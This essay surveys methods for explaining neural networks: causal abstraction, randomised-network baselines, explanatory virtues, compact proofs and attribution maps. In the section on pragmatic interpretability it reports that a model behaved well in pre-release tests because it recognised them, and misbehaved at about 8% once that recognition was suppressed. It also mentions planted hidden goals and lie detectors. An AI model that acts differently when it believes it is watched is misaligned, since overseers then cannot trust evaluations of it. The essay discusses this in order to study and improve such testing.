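Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative unless we assume something about how networks store information. Researchers usually assume that the storage is linear. This assumption avoids the theorem, but a linear translation may miss real structure. For example, Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, and a linear translation cannot separate the two. An unrestricted translation could recover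 this structure, but it could also appear to find it in a network with random weights.

Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. This is some reason to think linear translations miss little, but researchers who use only linear translations would be unlikely to find such a variable.

Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are classifiers trained on activations. A powerful probe may learn the task itself, and researchers never agreed how powerful a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear translations because the accuracy of these translations follows the model's skill, but they admit that they can't justify this preference formally. Even the linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so the translation may have computed part of the answer itself.

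### Dead salmons and statistical tests

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that appeared to respond. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. One demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with randomised weights. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

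Correcting for the number of comparisons removes weak correlations like these. It is harder to rule out a result that is far better than guessing but no better than the same method achieves on a random network. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but a statistical test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers passed this test. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is in the words themselves and survives random processing.

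The test is simple. If an explanation scores T on the trained network, and the same method gives B scores on B random networks, then

p = (1 + the number of random scores that are at least T) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks scores as high as T, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The non-linear translations that fitted untrained Pythia models perfectly would fail this test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions an explanation must answer about the network, including questions about interventions, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

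L(e) = the average over questions q of D(N(q), e(q)),

where N(q) is the network's answer, e(q) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and D measures the difference. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest error. If several tie, researchers should report all of them.

In the toy network that outputs the larger of its two components, L and R, suppose each component copies an input that is 0 or 1. If we only compare outputs on each input, the circuits {L}, {R} and {L, R} all have zero error. Preferring smaller circuits excludes {L, R} but leaves {L} and {R} tied, and simplicity can't break the tie because L and R are interchangeable. Interventions can separate the three circuits. If we force L to be 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but {R} predicts 0 because it doesn't include L. Forcing R to be 1 excludes {L} in the same way, so only {L, R} is left.

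When at least one candidate is exactly right, adding questions can shrink the set of exact explanations but never enlarge it. Here we knew which questions to ask, but in a large network, finding them is most of the work. Under the proposal, researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but they must report the choice. A comparison with random networks also can't distinguish between two circuits that both reproduce a trained network perfectly, because they get the same score.

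### Limiting the translation

If unrestricted translations prove nothing, one remedy is to limit their complexity. This excludes large lookup tables, but there is no agreed limit. It may be better to report how accuracy changes with complexity. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was trained, simpler non-linear translations began to fit, which suggests that the model was doing more of the computation and the translation less.

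But a limit on complexity will not generally leave only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues used simple translations that mostly divided the activations of a few neurons into "0" and "1", and thousands of explanations still passed. They also doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation only because it needs one more neuron.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some translation can map onto it, because the translation gives real control over the network's output. But they think a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody used to build the explanation. Their example is a child who sees two shapes and two faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If she compares the items in each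 pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down.

A lookup table is unlikely to pass a test on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a translation using one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Their translations had done well on new sentences when the same names could appear in both sets, so the choice of new inputs matters. For modular addition, we could fit a translation on some of the 12,769 pairs and test it on the rest.

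This seems the best available answer to the theorem, but it does little to rule out rival explanations of the XOR network. Apart from the noise added in training, XOR has only four inputs, and every explanation that passed already covers them. New inputs help only if the rival explanations predict different outputs for them.

### Requiring later layers to read the variables

Another approach is to accept a variable only if later parts of the network use it. Geiger and colleagues include use among their conditions for saying that something in a network represents a fact. They also mention it as one reason for linear translations, since later parts can easily use information that a linear function can extract. This is plausible for an ordinary layer, where each neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

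One of their examples is a circuit that takes two pairs and outputs true if the items match in both pairs or in neither. It computes this answer in one step and copies it to the output. It also computes whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses that result. A reversible translation can still turn this circuit into the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results, by defining "the second pair matches" as "the final answer agrees with the unused result". Requiring later parts of the circuit to read each variable rules out this explanation, because changing the unused result alone has no effect on the output.

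The condition is harder to apply to a deep network. Several layers together can read information that no single layer could, so we must decide how many steps of reading to allow, which is again a question about complexity. The condition also fails to rule out some rival explanations. In the toy network, the output reads both L and R, so {L} and {R} both satisfy the condition.

### Accepting several explanations

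We could also stop expecting a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network make the same predictions for every input and intervention that matters to us, we may not need to choose between them.

Agreement on the tests that someone happened to run is weaker than this. Suppose an engineer wants to remove the toy network's behaviour and has been told that L produces it. She ablates L, but R still produces the same output. If she had known that {L} and {R} tied, she would have ablated both. Ties matter even more to someone who believes that a network runs one particular algorithm, because the evidence for that claim has to single out that algorithm. In a large network nobody can list every explanation that would pass,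 but researchers can say which rivals they tested and which interventions excluded them.

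## Intelligibility, and explanation length as a measure of it

An explanation can pass every intervention test and hold up better than every rival, yet still be useless to its reader. The full trace of a computation is useless in this way because it has little intelligibility, the degree to which a person can use an explanation to reason about the network. The philosopher Henk de Regt proposed that a scientific theory is intelligible to scientists who can tell roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) applied this criterion to the models, including neural networks, that neuroscientists use to study the brain.

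Anyone who knows that the small distance network computes a distance can see that swapping the inputs or adding 10 to both won't change the output. The six multiplications for (5, 3) don't show either fact. De Regt and Dennis Dieks made a similar point about an oracle, a black box that predicts every observation perfectly. They wouldn't count it as a scientific theory, because scientists also want to grasp how the predictions come about.

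De Regt adds that intelligibility depends on a scientist's skills and background knowledge. Being able to picture a system is only one of these skills, though it often helps. A non-spatial computation may therefore be intelligible to someone with the right mathematics, even if nobody can picture it.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton observed in 2016 that researchers agree interpretability is desirable but disagree about what it is. Chirimuuta adopts one of the senses Lipton discussed, transparency, and asks what well-informed experts can know about the steps between input and output. One case is software that infers intended arm movements from recordings of the motor cortex. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction, that its firing rate varies with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended movement, and that the preferred directions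 are evenly spread. Neuroscientists now think these assumptions are false, but they used the method for nearly three decades, and it is easy to see what it will do. Later methods are more accurate but harder to follow. Chirimuuta concludes that predictive accuracy trades off against understanding, and that understanding often comes from idealisations that are strictly false.

This is hard to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's condition that a mechanistic explanation refer only to things actually in the network. One compromise is to allow idealisations whose limits are stated. For example, "The network subtracts the second number from the first" is false of the distance network in general, but it does not mislead a reader who knows that it holds only when the first number is larger.

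### Testing whether people can predict the network

Researchers usually measure intelligibility by simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone who has an explanation can predict the model's outputs. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input with an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person studies an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for a changed version of that input.

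*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a forward simulation study. Participants saw plots of a quantity over time and guessed which of two classes the AI had chosen for each. A heat map marked the stretch of the plot that had supposedly decided the AI's choice. Four groups saw heat maps that overlapped the truly decisive stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants learned the AI's answer after each guess during training but not during the test, where their score was the share of guesses that matched the AI. Because the groups differed only in the correctness of their heat maps, the design can show how wrong an explanation has to be before people predict worse.

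People may also predict a model's behavior well without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tested in two phases whether people, and language models acting as judges, made better predictions after reading the model's self-explanation.

The baseline problem is worst in modular addition. If a network has learned the task perfectly, anyone who can add will predict all 12,769 outputs correctly without knowing anything about the network. In a useful test, people would have to predict something that the task doesn't determine, such as the network's output after a researcher ablates a certain neuron. No published study appears to measure how well people make such predictions when given a circuit. Claims that circuits make networks understandable seem to rest mostly on the judgement of the researchers who found the circuits.

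Human studies are slow, so researchers often replace the people with another model. Sun trained a separate "agent model" on each type of explanation and compared how well the agents predicted the original model on the same test inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model in this role can bypass the explanation, because it may already know the task. An agent that does use the explanation may also have no trouble with a list of ten thousand weights that no person could take in.

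A high score wouldn't show that the explanation is faithful either, since the false squaring account of the distance network would earn one too.

### Explanatory virtues

In 2023 and 2024, two groups of researchers published analyses of the same network on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that the field needs agreed grounds for preferring one explanation to another. They collect "explanatory virtues", properties they take to be signs of truth, from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

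The Bayesian tradition asks how probable an explanation makes the data. Accuracy is the probability of the observations if the explanation is true, and precision is high when the explanation makes risky, specific predictions. A third Bayesian virtue is the explanation's prior probability, given what we already know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate how well an explanation E accounts for each observation alone from how well it ties them together, which they call co-explanation:

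CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ].

Suppose two neurons are each active on half of all inputs, and both are active on a particular input. An explanation that treats the neurons as independent gives this joint activation a probability of 1/4. An explanation under which they always agree gives it 1/2. Both explanations predict each neuron equally well on its own, but the second has a co-explanation of log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 1 bit, while the first has zero.

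The criteria of consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness come from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds on data that nobody had when it was made. Simplicity has at least three measures, which can give different results. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation posits, conciseness is its length in bits, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. A table of all the answers for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, so it isn't concise, but its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because a one-line program can print it.

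The physicist David Deutsch, following Karl Popper, wants explanations to be falsifiable and hard to vary. Suppose someone claims that the distance network subtracts the second number from the first, finds that this fails on (3, 5), and adds "except on (3, 5), where it outputs 2". The patched claim fits the data so far but still fails on (4, 6). Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) minus complexity, so that no small patch improves accuracy enough to offset its added length.

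The nomological tradition, which goes back to Carl Hempel, looks for general laws. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law. If everyone on a school board happened to be bald, that would be a fact but not a law, because nothing about the board requires its members to be bald.

When Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated existing methods against these virtues, circuits did poorly on co-explanation and on general laws, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. The ratings are judgements made with a rubric, not measurements. Simplicity is also less clearly a sign of truth for networks than for physics, since training doesn't have to produce the simplest algorithm that does the job. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right definition of simplicity as an open question.

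### Concepts that people lack

All of this assumes that people can understand some explanation of the network. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system that has learned to generalise, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle applies to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define. They offer no argument for the principle, but compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other.

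Networks may compute with concepts that people don't have. Some of these would only be unfamiliar, and a person could learn them with effort and a good teacher. Others might be "alien", meaning impossible to translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that interpretability may be fundamentally limited if networks rely heavily on alien concepts. They think a convincing case against even the weak principle should make researchers reconsider what they work on.

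The strong form of the principle is hard to falsify because it lets people use notes, tools and as much time as they need. A person with enough paper and several thousand years could follow the full trace of a language model's computation. The principle is worth testing only if it limits the length of the explanation or the time allowed for reading it.

Failures to explain a network don't settle the matter either, because we can't tell whether a concept is impossible to explain or just hasn't been explained yet. Work on modular addition slightly supports the optimistic view. Researchers found a network that added by arranging numbers around circles, and they could follow the method even though nobody teaches children to add that way. But this was one small network, and mathematicians already understood the task.

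### Adequate for a purpose

Someone who needs a network for a particular job may not have to wait for an answer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in late 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had given up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now judges its work by results on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Nanda (2025) presented the same change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

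Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour before release, it measured a rate of 0%. The model had become better at detecting tests and behaved well in them. Researchers then subtracted a steering vector, a direction in activation space computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts. This partly suppressed the model's detection of tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind takes the case to show that a very incomplete understanding of a model, such as these researchers had, can be enough.

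That was enough to show that the 0% could not be trusted. It is harder to say whether the 8% is a good estimate, because subtracting a vector might also cause misbehaviour directly. Google DeepMind names this as a core difficulty of such projects. To rule out a direct effect, a researcher needs to know what the vector does inside the model, and the pragmatic approach was meant to avoid the need for that kind of explanation.

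People can do well on proxy tasks without getting closer to the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would pass a benchmark full of them but miss a model that deceives without writing such an admission. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that planning for impact steers people away from basic science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, and the commenter doubted that they would have got far by considering only plans that might prove useful within ten years.

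Still, a proxy task can test understanding. In one that the DeepMind team recommends, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. This task has a known right answer and tests whether an explanation is useful to a person, so it avoids much of the trouble with simulatability. However, it works only for planted goals.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

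Measuring the length of an explanation requires no human subjects. The idea is that understanding something means being able to describe it briefly. A table of a pendulum's positions can run to any length, but the equation of motion and a starting position are enough to reproduce it.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made this idea precise for a small transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy, and set out to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy.

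Each proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number b, and a theorem that, for any network of this form, b never exceeds the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves that its accuracy is at least b. The bound is tight if b is close to the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

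The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million of them, and counts the correct answers. Its bound is exact, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion) and requires no understanding of the network.

A researcher has to know how the network works to write a shorter proof. The network has one attention head, which gives each of the four numbers a weight and passes on information about each in proportion to its weight. Gross and colleagues found that the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by one, and that the head mostly copies the numbers it attends to. On the input (20, 20, 20, 21), the three 20s together get about 0.87 times the weight of the 21, so the 21 gets slightly more than half of the total and the network should output 21. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since ablating the part of the attention score that depends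 on position left the average accuracy at 99.9%.

The "cubic" proof uses the fact that the network splits into separate parts and that the order of the numbers hardly matters. For the input (12, 40, 7, 25), the proof uses simpler inputs that keep the maximum, 40, and the last number, 25, but contain at most one other value, such as (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25). They keep the last number because the network gives its answer at that position. The proof extends the results for these inputs to the original one by assuming the least favourable order. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose three values, so this takes far less work than checking every input.

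| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column measures how much of the network a proof treats as unknown. Brute force treats the whole network as an arbitrary function that gives 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, which makes 64⁵, or 2³⁰, unknown numbers. For a proof that splits the network into its parts, the unknowns are mainly three 64-by-64 tables, one for attention, one for copying and one for the direct route that bypasses the head. Together the tables contain 12,288 numbers, or about 2¹⁴. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. This supports the idea that writing a short proof requires understanding the network, at least for a network of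 this size.

The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever it leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most damaging possible values. This worst-case ablation removes the arbitrary choice between zeros, averages and patched values that made circuit scores so unstable, but it is very pessimistic. If a hundred small errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't use any information about the signs must allow for 100. One refinement in how the sub-cubic proof handles the unexplained parts raised its bound from 34.9% to 70.2% for about the same number of operations.

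The networks do attend to larger numbers and copy them, and they are almost always right. The 70.2% figure is lower because it measures only what one can prove from a short description of the mechanism, so it doesn't mean that the explanation is wrong about three inputs in ten. Gross and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that a more faithful understanding gives a tighter bound for the same length.

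Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly because such proofs reward accuracy and simplicity together and can test an explanation from any source. But nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. A proof with 2²⁵ steps is also too long for a person to follow, even if it is short for a computer. A person can use the sentence about attending and copying, but proof length measures that sentence only by how much computation it saves.

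### Why a ZIP file is not an explanation

One objection to treating understanding as compression is that compressing a network's weights into a ZIP file plainly doesn't count as understanding the network. The online post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* answers that an explanation must also be easy to consult. Someone who understands a system can answer a question about one part without going through everything they know, whereas a ZIP file generally has to be unpacked from some earlier point. A reader replied that the ZIP method is fairly easy to modify so that any part can be read directly, which would produce a searchable file that still explains nothing.

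Other readers gave a better answer, that the ZIP file compresses the wrong thing. One of them suspected that it mostly exploits the wasteful way computers store the weights, and that random numbers would shrink about as much. Even if the weights were compressed perfectly, someone would have to unpack them and run the network to learn anything about its behaviour, and GPT-3 would still need its 175 billion multiplications for each token. The account of how inputs lead to outputs has to get shorter, and compact proofs measure the length of that account. Zipping the small transformer wouldn't reduce the number of runs in the brute-force proof.

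Sometimes a shorter description of the weights does give insight. The four numbers 0.588, −0.809, 0.809 and 0.588, arranged as a matrix, rotate any point in the plane by 54 degrees about the origin (the reader who gave this example wrote 36 degrees). Knowing this, we can tell without multiplying any matrices that applying the matrix twice rotates the point by 108 degrees. The description helps because it is about what the numbers do to an input.

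A short account of behaviour can still be unintelligible, so brevity is evidence of intelligibility only if the reader can also see the account's consequences. One example is the rule that repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x), starting from a number between 0 and 1. The rule fits on one line and leaves nothing out. But two starting values that differ by one part in ten million usually give unrelated results within about 25 steps, so nobody can predict the result without doing the calculation. The rule therefore fails de Regt's criterion almost completely.

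*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) accepts that complexity depends on the reader, and proposes instead to measure how an explanation is assembled from its parts, which is easier to compute. This measure should also give better scores to explanations that a person can understand one piece at a time, but that needs testing on people.

### Explaining the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think that a short account of a network trained on a complex task may not exist. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without ever losing, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go, despite long efforts to find one. Image recognition may be similar, because it depends on countless facts about the world that don't follow from anything simpler, such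 as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed networks were no easier to understand.

But programmers can define such a network and its training in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand. Lillicrap and Kording therefore propose to explain the architecture, the learning rule and the measure of error that training reduces, and to treat what the network learned from its data as detail that nobody can summarise. They point out that knowing these three things is also more useful than knowing the weights for building a different network.

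The proposal explains how a network came to be good at a task, whereas the question here is how the finished network produces its outputs. Gross and colleagues note that networks that share a training procedure and perform equally well can end up with very different weights, so knowing the procedure may not be enough to tell which algorithm a given network uses. Nor can anyone predict an output from the training code without running the training. Together, the code and data are a highly compressed description of the weights, apart from random choices, but they don't explain how the weights produce the network's behaviour.

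Lillicrap and Kording may still be right that much of a large network has no short description, though they allow that someone may find an intermediate language for trained networks. In late 2025, Google DeepMind considered near-complete reverse-engineering far from achievable.

### Brevity against faithfulness

When a network runs a short algorithm, a brief explanation can be faithful. For example, the sentence "The output is the distance between the inputs, found by subtracting both ways and dropping the negative result" describes the distance network exactly. Trained networks are rarely so simple. In the transformers that find the largest number, copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, so the explanation that the head "attends to larger numbers and copies them" leaves out an exception. The exception matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one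 input in ten thousand, so most readers would prefer an explanation without it. A language model may have a great many such exceptions, and each one makes the explanation either longer or less faithful.

Making an explanation easier to accept can also make it less faithful, even if it gets no shorter. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, asked language models to classify texts in languages such as Hindi and Bengali, quote the words that served as evidence, and explain the answer in either the same language or English. On a logical inference task with Bengali texts, one model's quoted evidence overlapped more with the evidence people had marked when it explained its answers in English (0.507) than in Bengali (0.375). The researchers also masked the quoted words to test whether the model's answer depended on them. For Hindi texts, the answer changed in 72% of cases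 when the explanation was in Hindi, but in only 46% when it was in English. The pattern did not hold in every case. With Chinese texts, English explanations lowered both measures for the same model, and in hate speech detection they were generally worse on both.

One way to remove the conflict is to change the network instead of the explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that the company Guide Labs trained to be interpretable. The company first labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts that people can understand. It then built the model so that its last step adds up contributions from concepts. For example, a score of 5 for the next word "Paris" might be the sum of 3 from the concept "France", 1.5 from "cities" and 0.5 from everything else.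 The sum is exact, so removing "France" at this step would lower the score to 2.

Madsen and colleagues report that constraining a model this way reduces its performance slightly, and that the loss doesn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and larger models lined up better with the human concepts. These are the company's own figures. In late 2025, Google DeepMind had seen no sign that such techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable models. Madsen and colleagues calculate that the concept module, which is 4% of Steerling-8B, would be less than 1% of a model as large as those, but they haven't trained one.

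The exact sum also covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer determines that "France" is relevant, and that part is as hard to explain as before. A list of 33,000 concepts can't express everything a language model needs, so the design includes an unlabeled channel for whatever the list leaves out. If the model uses concepts that people lack, that channel is one place those concepts could be.

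## Attribution maps

An attribution map is about as brief as an explanation of a network can be. It scores each part of one input by how much that part contributed to one output. The parts are pixels or small patches in an image, and tokens in text. For images, software usually overlays the scores on the picture as a heat map. The format is very popular. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, notes that Grad-CAM, one method for making heat maps, already had more than 20,000 citations.

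### Three ways to compute the scores

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. On (5, 3), raising the first number by 0.1 raises the distance network's output by 0.1, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, so the gradients are 1 and −1. But gradients only describe tiny changes. Suppose a network's output rises with its input until both reach 1, then stays at 1. On an input of 5 the gradient is zero, even though the output would be lower if the input were below 1.

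Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. For a network f, an input x and a baseline b, the score of part j is

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xⱼ at the point b + α(x − b)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example that levels off, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first fifth of the way to 5 and 0 after that, so the score is 5 × 0.2 = 1. For the distance network on (5, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), the gradients are 1 and −1 all the way, so the scores are 5 and −3. They add up to 2, the difference between the output on (5, 3) and the output on the baseline.

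Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be the output when we know only the inputs in the set S. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. In other words, we reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much the output changes when we reveal j, and average this over every possible order. For the distance network, let an unknown input count as 0. If we reveal the 5 first, the output goes from 0 to 5, and revealing the 3 brings it down to 2. In the other order, the 3 takes the output from 0 to 3 and the 5 takes it to 2. The 5 therefore contributes 5 or −1, which averages to 2, and the 3 contributes −3 or 3, which averages to 0.

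Integrated gradients give (5, −3) and Shapley values give (2, 0) for the same network, input and baseline. Both pairs add up to 2, and both are calculated correctly. But the second input has a Shapley value of zero even though raising it from 3 to 4 would halve the output, so a score of zero doesn't mean that an input has no effect on the output.

### Knowing where but not what

In the usual modular addition experiment, the inputs are arbitrary symbols, so we can't change one slightly. We could compute gradients with respect to the symbols' embeddings, but Shapley values are easier because they only require treating each input as known or unknown.

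Take p = 113 and a network that always adds correctly. We score the probability that it names the right sum, drawing any unknown input at random from the 113 possibilities. If we know neither input, this probability is 1/113. Knowing only a doesn't help, because each value of b gives a different sum and all of them are equally likely, so the probability is still 1/113. The same goes for knowing only b. With both inputs it is 1. The Shapley value of a is therefore

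φₐ = ½ × (1/113 − 1/113) + ½ × (1 − 1/113) = 56/113 ≈ 0.496,

and b gets the same.

This calculation doesn't depend on the values of a and b, so the map is identical for all 12,769 input pairs. It would also be identical for a network that subtracts modulo 113, or one that has memorised any table in which every answer appears once in each row and column. The map correctly shows that both inputs matter equally, but it doesn't show what the network does with them, which is what we wanted to explain.

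Müller makes the same distinction for images, noting that a heat map shows which parts of an image the network uses but not how it uses them. If a bird classifier's map highlights the beak, the network may be using the beak's colour, its shape or its length relative to the head.

### Randomisation checks

A map may not depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that reflects what the original network learned should change a great deal in both tests.

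Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but guided backpropagation failed. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but only if they took the plus and minus signs into account. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after they had randomised many layers. This is partly because the formula multiplies each gradient by xⱼ − bⱼ. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, with black as the baseline, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are,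 so the digit stands out even in a random network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome of these tests depends on the images. It used pictures containing two objects, and trained some networks to label the first object and some to label the second. Guided backpropagation passed this version, since its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label. Some failures in the original tests may therefore be due to pictures that had only one thing worth highlighting.

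More recent methods give mixed results when weights are randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and its maps change substantially when its weights are randomised. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats attribution as a collection of weighted paths that run from the output back to the pixels. Randomising the last layer alone changed the paths sharply. The maps, which add up the paths ending at each pixel, changed less. For one image transformer, the scores from a fully random network still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original scores, the highest of any method in the comparison. Reducing the paths to a map therefore lost much of the information that distinguished the trained network from a random one.

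The same work adjusted its method to produce sharper, more plausible-looking maps. These matched the outlines of the objects better than any other method's maps (0.711, against 0.644 for the next best), but they were less faithful than those of several older methods, doing worse at identifying the pixels whose removal most affects the output.

### The impossibility theorem

People often use attribution maps to answer questions about small changes. Someone denied a loan by a bank's model, for example, might take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference is unreliable for any method that is both complete and linear.

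An attribution method is complete if its scores always add up to the network's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a network sums separate functions of each input, every input gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the most common form of Shapley attribution, have both properties, and people often cite them as reasons to trust these methods.

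An example with one input shows the problem. If the baseline is 0, completeness requires the score to be f(x) − f(0). One network computes f(x) = x. Another computes 3x until x reaches 0.5, and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so both get a score of 1. But if x rises slightly above 1, the first network's output goes up and the second's goes down. The proof extends this to any number of inputs. Whatever a network does near the input being explained, we can change its behavior farther from that input to give the score any value.

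The theorem has three conditions:

- the input can take a continuous range of values around its actual value (the proof would also work for discrete inputs with more than a few values);
- the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about;
- the family of possible networks is rich enough to include functions that are bent in this way.

Neural networks of a reasonable size meet the third condition, but models known to be linear do not, and the common methods give the right answer for them.

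Under these conditions, suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a network has a certain behaviour near an input. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, across all the possible networks, of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity the lowest probability of correctly ruling it out when it isn't. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no way of reading the map can guarantee a better combination.

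This is a worst case, and training might rarely produce networks with such bends. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other methods that use only the network's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on tables with few columns, but every method performed close to chance on images.

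Their remedy is to change the input and run the network again. To find out whether a network reacts to an input, we can try n random values within δ of the original and see whether any of them changes the output by more than ε. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, this test never gives a false positive, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials give a probability of at least 92%. The number of trials needed rises steeply when several inputs may act together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten pixels.

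Repeated trials answer the loan applicant's question directly, so the theorem is mainly a reason to match the method to the question.

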